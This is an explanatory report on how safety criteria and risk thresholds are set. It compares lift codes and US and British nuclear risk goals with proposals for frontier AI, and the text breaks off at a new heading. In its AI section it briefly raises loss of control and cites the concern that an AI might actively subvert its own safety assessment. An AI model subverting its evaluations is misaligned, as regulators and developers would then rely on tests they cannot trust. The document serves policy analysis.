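# Shared safety criteria for deploying AI: how they are set, tested and kept in step with capability

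## What a safety criterion is and why it often comes late

A safety criterion is a checkable condition, stated in advance, that a system must meet to be deployed (put into use) or stay deployed. Lifts, airliners, medicines and nuclear reactors all have such criteria. Artificial intelligence (AI) has few that both regulators and developers accept, and those few quickly become outdated because AI systems keep improving.

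Most of the debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Regulators and developers mainly discuss four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons made with a model's help, loss of control (people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes), and automated AI research, in which models build better models faster than people can check them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) count help with hacking among the threats that frontier systems make worse. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan treat loss of control as a catastrophe that could happen in the fairly near future.

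### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Engineers developed the vocabulary of safety for machines, and it applies well enough to AI. One version is in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC for committees that draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A lift car hanging above a deep shaft is a hazard even if no lift in the building has ever fallen.

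Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm once it does. For the lift, these are the number of people who ride in it, the chance that a rope snaps, and the chance that something catches the car. A safeguard can change any of these factors or the severity. A second rope makes a fall less likely, a brake stops the car if it drops too fast, and a buffer at the bottom of the shaft softens the landing.

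Some risk always remains after all that, and engineers call it residual risk. ISO/IEC therefore define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. They use "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms for the level of risk that people accept in a given setting, based on the current values of society. Calling a lift safe thus combines a measurement with a decision about how much residual risk is acceptable, and testing cannot supply that decision. The guide advises drafters to avoid the word "safety" where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers tend to take the word as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

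The same guide warns that a record of few or no accidents does not show that the risk is low, which matters a good deal for new technologies. If a disaster has a one in fifty chance of happening each year, ten years will most likely pass without one.

### Goals, criteria, proxies and procedures

Discussions of AI safety often confuse four things that are separate in the lift example. The first is a goal, such as that nobody should die in a falling car. *Annex I Essential Health and Safety Requirements* (2014), part of the European Union's law on lifts, sets such a goal by requiring whoever designs the ropes and their attachments to minimise the risk of the car falling. A goal gives designers a direction, but an inspector cannot fail a lift on this one because "minimise" does not specify how far the risk must be reduced. "No catastrophic harm from AI" is likewise too imprecise for an inspector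 to apply.

A safety criterion defines what counts as failing. It can be a pass-or-fail requirement. Under the same law, for example, a device independent of the ropes must be able to stop the lift car at its full rated load and at the highest speed the installer expects. A criterion can also be a number, such as a yearly probability of a fatal fall that the lift must stay below. A numerical criterion of this kind is a risk threshold.

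Inspectors can't watch a new lift for thirty years before letting passengers in, so they use a proxy, a measurement that stands in for what they care about. They load the car to 1.25 times its rated load and look for distortion or deterioration. A good result is strong evidence that the lift is safe today, but much weaker evidence that it will be safe after its rope has rusted for a decade. The usual proxy for AI is a score on a test of what a model can do. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers currently work mostly with capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, whereas older industries would state the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability score leaves out much that determines the risk, such as how many people want to misuse the model and what defences they would meet.

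Some rules require procedures, such as assessing risks, commissioning an audit or keeping a logbook. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* describes rules of this kind, in which the regulator directs firms to plan towards a public goal but lets them choose the means. A procedure may be the best rule available when nobody can yet describe the desired result in checkable terms. But a company can carry out every audit it promised and still release a dangerous system, because a duty to audit does not by itself specify which findings would be bad enough to stop the release. Similarly, readers who learn that outside experts tested a model still don't know whether it met any standard.

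### Prescriptive and performance rules

Safety criteria can be prescriptive, requiring a certain part or method, or performance-based, requiring a certain result but leaving firms some freedom in how they achieve it (Coglianese, 2017, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*). European lift law uses both. It prescribes at least two ropes for a car that hangs on ropes, each with its own anchorage. It also requires that the deceleration not injure the people inside when the emergency device stops the car, but lets the engineer decide how to achieve this.

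The distinction is not always clear. The Mercatus Center quotes an American court, which remarked in a 1988 case against General Motors that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring cars to have lights.

Prescriptive rules, such as how many ropes a lift must have, are easy to check and draw on decades of experience with what breaks. But they were written for the designs their drafters knew, and a rule about ropes doesn't help with a lift that has none. Bialy (2014), in *The Global Relevance of Performance-Based Codes*, argues from the manufacturer's side that if an inventor had to wait for a change in the prescriptive code, the product would no longer be new by the time the code allowed it. Bialy spent 33 years at the lift maker Otis, and manufacturers profit from quick approvals, so the argument calls for some caution. The lift industry found a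 way round this problem without dropping the old code. North American engineers wrote a second code in performance terms, and builders may now choose between the two. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Performance-based safety code* (2025), for example, allows a lift to follow the performance code, in whole or in part, as an alternative to the prescriptive one. The performance code grew out of international requirements whose current edition, ISO's *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (2018), sets out what the builder must achieve for each hazard and leaves the method open.

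Europe reached a similar arrangement by combining the two styles. The law sets broad requirements, and detailed technical standards support it, 14 of them according to a 2026 European Union document. A builder who follows the standards is presumed to have met the law, and one with an unusual design can try to satisfy the broad requirements directly. The law can stay unchanged for years while engineers revise the standards.

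Performance rules therefore seem well suited to AI, where a rule about this year's model design could be useless next year. But measuring compliance with them is demanding. ISO/IEC want a performance-based standard to list the risks it is meant to control, state a clear requirement for each safeguard, and describe in detail how to verify it. Their example is a mobile machine that must stop within a set number of metres when travelling at 20 kilometres an hour. Few properties of an AI model are as easy to measure, or as hard to dispute, as braking distance.

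A performance rule can fail badly when the measurement is weak. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Coglianese recalls that Volkswagen evaded the American limit on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years. Even without fraud, firms may "teach to the test", meeting the letter of the standard as cheaply as possible while doing little for its purpose. Coglianese adds that researchers know surprisingly little about how performance standards work in practice, and that much of the enthusiasm for them rests on theory.

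### What makes a criterion shared

A regulator and a developer share a criterion when they accept the same definition of what the system must do, the same test for whether it does so, and the same consequence if it fails. They need to agree on all three before the test, or the side that dislikes the result will dispute the definition.

The final inspection of a European lift shows how a safety criterion works. The requirements are public. The installer applies to a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has recognised as competent to inspect. The inspectors run the lift empty and fully loaded, check that the safety devices work when the power fails, and carry out the overload test. If the lift passes, the body issues a certificate. If the body refuses, it must give detailed reasons and list the corrections needed. The installer must declare in writing that it has not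 submitted the same application to another body, and must return to the same body after a refusal, so it is hard to shop around for a lenient inspector.

A shared definition of safety can be applied inconsistently if there is no common test for meeting it. Before North America had its performance code for lifts, local authorities could approve an unusual lift if the maker showed that it was as safe as the existing code required, but each authority decided for itself what that meant. According to Bialy, some authorities demanded extensive documents and others very little for identical products, and many lacked the staff to judge what they received.

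Behrens and Özcan compared AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. In those industries, a government agency commonly decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the company must demonstrate that its product meets it. In AI they found mainly self-governance, in which a developer promises to watch for a loosely defined condition and may respond with a loosely defined measure. Such a promise is better than none, but an outsider would struggle to show that the developer had broken it.

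### Why criteria come late

Behrens and Özcan found that several dangerous industries settled their safety criteria surprisingly late, often only after an accident had caught the public's attention. The United States, for example, got its first safety guidelines and procedures for federally owned dams with an act of 1978, after several major dams had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in England, gave the best-known explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018), because firms have built factories, workers have learned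 trades, and other people have made plans that depend on the technology staying as it is. European lift law contains a small example. A lift should have free space beyond the car's highest and lowest positions, so that nobody gets crushed there. Many buildings that predate this requirement have no room for the space, so the law lets governments approve other means of protection for them.

Legal scholars describe a related difficulty, the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts do. In the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy rules for information technology, which often fit an earlier version of the technology. The result may be an obsolete rule or no rule at all. One way to measure the gap is regulatory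 lag, the time between a technology's coming into use and a binding, checkable standard for it.

Adam Thierer, a critic of early regulation, argues in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) that Collingridge's dilemma is in a sense the pacing problem restated. The two overlap, but they need different solutions. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know what the law should require while a technology was still new.

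### The case for waiting

The main objection to early criteria is that if nobody knows what to write, it may be better to wait. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explicitly defends doing less. It argues that forecasts of technology are unreliable and that early statutes have hidden drawbacks, including biased enforcement and regulatory capture (the regulated industry gains control of its regulator). Courts should instead build up the law case by case. Rinehart's *The Value of Waiting* (2025) uses finance theory to reach a similar view of AI bills. It argues that changing the rules for every innovation risks getting governance wrong, so waiting has a value of its own, just as an investor who postpones an irreversible purchase keeps the chance to learn something first.

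The objectors can point to two cases in the history of product safety in which a faulty standard did harm. American regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average adult man, and bags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults. Regulators also required child-resistant containers for medicines, but many adults found them hard to open and left the aspirin open once they had opened it, which put children at greater risk of poisoning. Coglianese describes both in The Regulatory Review as examples of tunnel vision, in which the regulator measured one thing and lost sight of the rest.

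But waiting is also a choice, and it overlooks some consequences. While legislators wait, somebody's standard still applies, usually the developer's. The comparison with an investor also assumes that acting later will remain practical. Collingridge gives reason to doubt this, because entrenchment makes action harder and more expensive. Courts are limited in a different way, since they mostly compensate people after an injury. That can work tolerably for frequent, modest harms, where people can learn from each case, but it is a poor way to learn about a harm that might happen once and be irreversible.

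The air bag and aspirin bottle examples also support the other side of the argument, because regulators eventually replaced the narrow tests with better ones. The new air bag tests covered smaller passengers, and the new bottle tests covered how easily adults could open them. The bottle tests took years to replace, and it is fair to criticize that delay. But that is a criticism of slow revision, and a government can revise quickly only if it has planned to.

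Collingridge also leaned toward this view. The remedies Genus and Stirling list from his work include keeping several technical options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment before it sets in. He wanted decisions to be corrigible, meaning that people can discover a mistake and correct it without ruinous consequences. On that view, the objection to early rules is strong when a rule fixes technical details nobody understands yet, but much weaker when it names a result and a test and sets a time for reviewing both.

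Careful wording alone is not enough to keep a rule correctable. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argues that laws drafted in technology-neutral language may treat existing technologies properly and still fail as technology changes, so the wider set of institutions around the text is what matters. Lift law gives a modest example. A notified body that has certified a lift design must keep up with the state of the art, decide whether new knowledge casts doubt on the approval, and tell the certificate holder if further investigation is needed.

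## How nuclear regulators put a number on acceptable risk

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to write whatever rules would give "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress did not define the phrase and left the AEC to work out what it meant in practice. The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), did not adopt numerical safety goals until 1986, after a long argument that the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces in detail.

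### Safety by judgment

The Atomic Energy Commission set numerical limits for routine radiation. Its first rules took effect in 1957 and limited members of the public to a tenth of the dose that a radiation worker could receive, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of its regulation. An inspector can check such a limit with an instrument, but nobody could measure the risk of a severe accident at a power plant, because none had happened. In 1956 the chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts who reviewed each application, told Congress that whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

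In 1957 WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory report for the AEC, estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor about 30 miles from a city might cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. For the likelihood it had only experts' guesses, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor per year, too wide a range to base a criterion on. Congress still had to decide that year how much accident insurance the government should add to the $60 million per reactor that private insurers offered. Senator Clinton Anderson settled on $500 million, "rather arbitrarily" in the words of the NRC history, to avoid an open-ended commitment to the industry.

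Regulators used design-basis accidents instead of probabilities. They chose a set of severe failures, such as a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water, and made pessimistic assumptions about what would follow. The applicant had to show that the plant's safeguards could handle these accidents. A plant could fail this test, so it was a real safety criterion. But passing it proved little about accidents not on the list, and neither the regulator nor the applicant had to say how much remaining risk they were accepting.

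The AEC also had to promote nuclear power, and in 1956 its two duties conflicted. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers understood fast breeders much less well than water-cooled reactors, and the advisory committee found there was too little information to give assurance that Fermi 1 could run there without endangering the public. The AEC withheld the committee's report from the governor of Michigan and from Congress's own atomic energy committee (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). It then issued a construction permit with the word "conditional" added. One of the commissioners who voted for the permit admitted that they would not ordinarily issue one before reasonable safety requirements had been met, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. In 1966 a loose piece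 of metal blocked the coolant in Fermi 1 and some of its fuel melted, but no one outside the plant was harmed.

By then reactors were increasing in size faster than operators were gaining experience with them. Utilities ordered 20 nuclear units in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many were 800 megawatts or more, when nobody had run one much above 200. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its caseload grew by about 600 percent.

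The larger cores also undermined regulators' assumption that the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, would hold in whatever a melted core released. At the advisory committee's urging, the AEC set up a task force, which concluded in 1967 that a melted core might breach the containment if the emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended on how reliable that cooling was, which regulators could not determine from a list of design-basis accidents.

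F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed a different kind of criterion in the same year. Farmer's graph plotted the size of a radioactive release, in curies of iodine-131, against how often it might happen. A sloping line separated acceptable accidents from unacceptable ones, so a plant might have a small leak now and then but a large one only very rarely. The line was a risk threshold in the full sense because it combined probability and severity. Using it required calculating how often accidents would happen.

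Congress meanwhile dealt with the conflict of duties by splitting the AEC in two, under an act that President Ford signed on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). One new agency took over energy research and development, and the other, the NRC, opened on 19 January 1975 to regulate.

### How probabilistic risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the frequency of an unprecedented accident by breaking it into failures that have been observed. Analysts first list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of electric power. For each event, they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard either works or fails. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The tree for this break has two safeguards, with invented figures, and three endpoints.

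| Emergency cooling | Containment | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (99 in 100) | Not needed | Core stays intact | 990 in 1,000,000 |
| Fails (1 in 100) | Holds (9 in 10) | Core melts, little escapes | 9 in 1,000,000 |
| Fails (1 in 100) | Fails (1 in 10) | Core melts, large release | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The analysts get a figure such as the 1 in 100 from a second diagram, a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its causes. If either of two pumps can cool the core, and each fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. The analysts repeat this for every starting event, add up the branches that end in a melted core, and estimate how far the wind would carry the radioactivity and how many people it would reach.

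Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to a cable seal. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor, according to the NRC. In the example above, if one shared cause disabled both pumps one time in twenty, the cooling would fail about six times in a hundred and the core would melt about six times as often.

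### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The first full-scale assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of October 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed two American plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. They expected most melts to kill few people or none. According to the study's summary, an accident killing a thousand people among a hundred reactors was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many.

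In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the NRC that the study's method was sound and that regulators should use it more. But the group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it found the stated margins of error "greatly understated". In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water, and a relief valve stuck open. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The study had anticipated this sort of accident. Regulators had concentrated on a large pipe suddenly breaking, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, ordinary upsets and human error contributed more to the risk.

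By the time of the accident, American power reactors had run for some 400 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt by then was about 2 percent. One event can't refute an estimate like that, but it made Lewis's doubts about the margins look well founded. The study was also too pessimistic about what happens after a melt, at least in this case. The steel vessel held the molten fuel, and very little radioactive iodine got out.

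### The 1986 safety goals

The advisory committee asked the NRC for numerical goals within weeks of the accident, and the presidential commission that investigated it wanted a clearer statement of how safe a reactor should be. The advisory committee proposed a trial set of numbers in 1980. After two workshops, a draft in 1982 and a two-year trial starting in 1983, the NRC adopted a final policy in August 1986.

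The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal policy sets two qualitative goals. People should bear "no significant additional risk" from a nuclear plant, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other viable ways to generate electricity. Two numerical targets make these goals measurable. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

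An American's chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 a year, which gives the first limit:

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5/10,000,000 per year

The same step for cancer starts from about 2 in 1,000 a year and gives 2 in a million.

The commissioners chose the 0.1 percent limit without deriving it from a calculation. Many industry commenters wanted 1 percent, which would have allowed ten times the risk. According to the NRC history, the commissioners reasoned that at 0.1 percent, people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry about it. They added that a risk somewhat above the limit would not necessarily be significant. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute had proposed an upper bound of one death a year per 10,000 people, two hundred times the commissioners' limit for prompt deaths. He paired it with a much stricter design target of one death a year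 per 100 million people, to leave a margin for uncertainty in the estimates.

An operator can't observe a risk of 5 in 10 million, so engineers needed limits on the reactor itself. The best known is that severe core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. This limit did not come from the health goals. Both the advisory committee and an industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, had proposed it by 1981. The Forum reasoned that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island should happen no more than once in several decades across all the reactors it expected. The commissioners put the number in both drafts of their policy, left it out of the final version in 1986, and brought it back in 1990 as a benchmark for judging their own rules.

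The limit on releases took longer to set. The 1986 policy suggested that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years but did not define "large". The staff spent years trying to define it and gave up in 1993, after finding that any reasonable definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals behind it. In 1997 they turned to large early releases, which occur before people nearby can evacuate, and set a limit of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years. This limit does follow from the health goal. If a reactor has such a release once in 100,000 years, and the release has at most a one in twenty chance of killing the average person within a mile, that person's yearly risk of death from it is at most 5 in 10 million, which meets the goal.

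These numbers guide the NRC but do not bind the plants. According to an NRC (1998) staff paper, the commissioners told their staff in a 1990 memorandum to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough". In the same memorandum, they ruled that uncertainties were still too large to turn the numbers into licensing requirements. The NRC still decides case by case whether a plant offers adequate protection, based mostly on the plant's compliance with detailed rules. Regulatory lag in nuclear power is hard to measure because binding rules on pipes, pumps and routine doses came fairly early, but the NRC did not state an acceptable level of accident risk until 1986 and has never made one binding.

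The goals also exclude sabotage, because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring its probability. That omission matters for any technology people might deliberately misuse. The commissioners set no goal for contaminated land either. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan killed nobody through acute radiation but drove more than 100,000 people from their homes, so a plant could meet both health goals and still displace a region's population. The advisory committee afterward wanted to explore changes to the framework, but the commissioners chose instead to update their guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

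The NRC did not tighten its numbers as reactors improved, and its policy statement has not changed since 1986. By 1990 the industry was designing new reactors for core damage less than once in 100,000 years, ten times better than the benchmark. The NRC praised this but declined to require it.

### The British alternative

Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its own criteria in 1988 and revised them in 1992. They set two thresholds, whereas the American criteria set one. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public is unacceptable, whatever the benefits. Below about 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable and the regulator asks for little more. Between the two thresholds, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the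 reduction in risk is worth.

Suppose a filter would save 0.4 lives on average over a power station's lifetime, and the government values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is then £800,000. An operator would struggle to justify refusing to fit the filter if it cost £1 million, but would have a good case if it cost £50 million.

The American advisory committee's trial goals of 1980 had a similar structure, with an upper limit, a lower goal and a price for each death averted. The commissioners dropped most of that structure but kept cost-benefit analysis in their rule on upgrades to existing plants, which requires the NRC to show that an upgrade beyond adequate protection would substantially improve safety and justify its cost. In Britain, the operator must show why a further safeguard is not worth fitting, so its duty grows when safeguards become cheaper or better, without anyone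 revising a number. But an operator can't know in advance exactly what will be enough, and inspectors may disagree about what "grossly" means.

### Checking the numbers against real accidents

Five large power reactors have suffered core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If they had all just met the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year, the average result would have been two melts. Three or more would happen by chance about a third of the time, and five or more about one time in twenty. How well the record fits the benchmark therefore depends on whether Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled three reactors, counts as one accident or three. If it counts as one, the record fits tolerably well. It fits Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year less well, since the average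 result at that rate would be only one melt.

This is a weak test, because it mixes American reactors with a Soviet design that lacked a Western-style containment and a Japanese site with poor flood protection. The United States alone has had one such melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year. Nearly seventy years of commercial operation is enough to rule out a badly wrong number but not to confirm a good one. Fukushima also showed that the shared causes that worried Lewis's group can damage several reactors at once.

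### Did regulation stall the industry?

Critics of the NRC blame strict regulation for the long halt in American reactor building. Bloomberg Government's *US Unveils New Reactor Licensing to Streamline Nuclear Buildout* (2026) reports that NRC approval often takes years and is widely seen as a major bottleneck. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to half-built plants, so their owners had to redo finished work while paying interest on the loans.

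The timing also points to weak demand. Growth in electricity use slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock. Reactor orders stopped in 1978, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered since 1974. Most of that collapse came before Three Mile Island, and all of it before the safety goals. The earlier boom was partly due to prices below cost, as General Electric and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on plants they sold at a fixed price. Weak demand seems to explain the end of orders better than regulation does, while regulation seems to be one of several reasons the finished plants cost so much.

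Congress and the White House have nonetheless acted on the view that licensing is too slow. A 2019 law required the NRC to write a framework for advanced reactors, the ADVANCE Act of 2024 pushed for quicker reviews, and Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. The new framework, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. The NRC finished it more than a year before the legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Part 53 is optional and less prescriptive than the older routes, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that Part 53 gives probabilistic risk assessment a central role, rather than the complementary one it has in the older routes.

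Even so, applicants may propose their own measures of overall risk and their own targets, and the NRC (2026) told commenters that no single requirement governs whether a plant is "safe enough". One commenter complained that the risk measures seemed to have no formal basis. The flexibility helps a developer with an unusual design, but developer and regulator may have to negotiate the criterion case by case, much as local authorities once did with unusual lifts.

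Another dispute concerned the 25 rem dose that Part 53 uses for design-basis accidents. A commenter pointed out that federal guidance advises sheltering or evacuating people at a projected dose of 1 to 5 rem. The NRC kept the 25 rem figure, replying that it is a tool for choosing safeguards and was never meant as an acceptable dose.

Later changes in 2026 mostly concern procedure. One rule aims to finish most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months, partly by starting them before staff complete their technical review. *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the rule leaves safety standards unchanged. Another rule lets applicants use test data from reactors that the Energy or War Department has demonstrated, provided they identify any differences that could affect safety. Larger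 revisions are still proposals, including a 553-page licensing overhaul that Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls possibly the most consequential in a generation.

Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the executive order also directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. That brings back some of the tension Congress tried to remove in 1974, although the NRC still has no reactors of its own to promote. In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel and safety-significant issues. The committee's chairman supports the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A reactor as unfamiliar as Fermi 1 would still go to the committee. But the committee's 1960s warning about core melts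 concerned larger versions of a familiar design, and under the new rule someone would have to recognise such a problem as significant before sending it to the committee.

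## Choosing an acceptable level of risk for AI

Every company that releases an AI model accepts some risk on other people's behalf, even if it never states how much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a release that raises the chance of someone acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01 percent. They found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the probability and severity of harm they would accept. Their paper was one of the first to examine in detail how to choose such a limit for AI and who should choose it.

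### Why a reactor's number does not carry over

Unlike reactors, AI models have no list of parts with known failure rates, and there is little data on past incidents. Koessler and colleagues add that people poorly understand how AI systems work and why they fail, so risk estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also divided between developers, who know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack and with what skill.

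Much of the harm from AI would be deliberate. Unlike a failing pump, an attacker who meets one safeguard looks for a way around it. An AI regulator that left deliberate harm out of its limits, as the NRC did with sabotage, would miss cyberattacks and biological weapons, two of the dangers that worry people most. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies catastrophic risks from AI, points out that in mature fields the system under assessment cannot actively subvert the assessment, as an AI might.

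The NRC could also set a limit for people living within a mile of a reactor because a reactor does one job in one place, whereas a general-purpose model does many tasks all over the world. Some people object that a risk limit for the model's developer is like holding an electricity company responsible for everything its customers plug in. Koessler and colleagues respond that the limit should be narrowed, not abandoned, since courts already refuse to hold people liable for everything they help to cause. A regulator could begin with single events that cause large-scale harm, where no other company stands between the developer and the harm.

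The number depends on which harms the limit covers. American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. A limit for AI likewise means little unless it specifies which harms it covers and over what period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit the business cycle, but that would be too short to cover a weapon that takes several years to develop.

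### A fixed limit on probability and severity

*Affirmative safety* (2024) gives illustrative limits that a regulator might set: 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Putting such different dangers on one scale makes it easier to notice if a developer is strict about cyberattacks but lax about biological weapons. Such a list also settles in advance how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable in hindsight, and by then the model exists and customers are waiting.

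However, the list gives no time period, and its limits apply to each developer separately. If 1 in 100,000 were a yearly limit and ten developers each ran exactly that risk, the chance of a catastrophe over thirty years would be about 0.3 percent. Many people who would accept the yearly limit for one developer might well reject that total risk.

Most regulators in other industries seem to have borrowed their risk limits from one another, and many have ended up with a yearly risk of death of one in a million for an individual. They agree less about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people runs from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for Swiss tunnels and fixed installations. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so anyone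 who copies one still has to choose which to copy.

The borrowed rules also become unworkable at the scale of harm that some people fear from AI. The Dutch nuclear regulator requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times rarer. It allows an accident killing 10 people once in 100,000 years and one killing 1,000 people once in a billion years. Extended to the death of all 8 billion people, the same formula gives a limit of about 1 in 64 billion trillion a year, which is too low for any test or calculation to show that an AI system meets it.

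Another method is to infer what level of risk people find acceptable from the risks they already take in daily life, such as driving. But drivers choose to make the trip and benefit from it, unlike someone who catches an engineered virus.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until risk estimates become more reliable, a risk limit should inform decisions about AI but not determine them. For now, they want developers to use the limit mainly to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, and then to base release decisions on tests of those capabilities. They also concede that a company that can't change the limit may be tempted to underestimate the risk instead. One remedy is to split the estimate among several assessors, so that one judges how likely an attacker is to acquire a dangerous organism, another how likely the attacker is to grow enough of it, and so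 on. This makes it harder for any one assessor to manipulate the overall estimate.

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research centre at the University of Oxford, brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss how to sort AI systems by risk. In *Risk Tiers* (2025), Caputo, Campos and colleagues recommend numerical limits where the data can support them. They think cybersecurity is a good candidate because organisations already report incidents and minor attacks on weak systems will probably come before major attacks on strong ones. For harms that are hard to measure, such as damage to fundamental rights, they would describe harmful scenarios and judge how far each has come about. This is more honest than inventing a probability, but reasonable people could easily judge the same scenario differently.

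It is also unclear how to combine different risks, such as a chance of deaths and a loss of privacy, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers mostly accept or reject risks one at a time.

### Setting risk against benefits

A risk limit set without considering benefits is the same for a model that speeds up cancer research as for one that mostly writes spam. Koessler and colleagues therefore want whoever defines a limit to consider benefits when setting it, even if a company is not allowed to cite benefits later to justify exceeding it.

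Shipping regulators have tried to calculate an acceptable level of risk. They started from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and estimated its benefit to society from company revenues. This gave them a ratio of benefit to deaths, which they applied to ships. The method would work less well for AI because much of the benefit, such as a fundamental advance in science, may not show up in revenue.

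Caputo and colleagues at Oxford ran into similar trouble, noting that nobody can predict how likely a particular model is to help cure cancer, or explain how to compare economic growth with deaths in a terrorist attack. They would like to count benefits eventually, but recommend concentrating on harm until the measurements improve. That rule is defensible for now, but by counting only the model's dangers it leaves out the harm to a patient who misses a treatment because a model came out two years late. Adding up benefits and harms, however, would hide the fact that the people who profit from a model may not be the ones it endangers.

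### No worse than what exists

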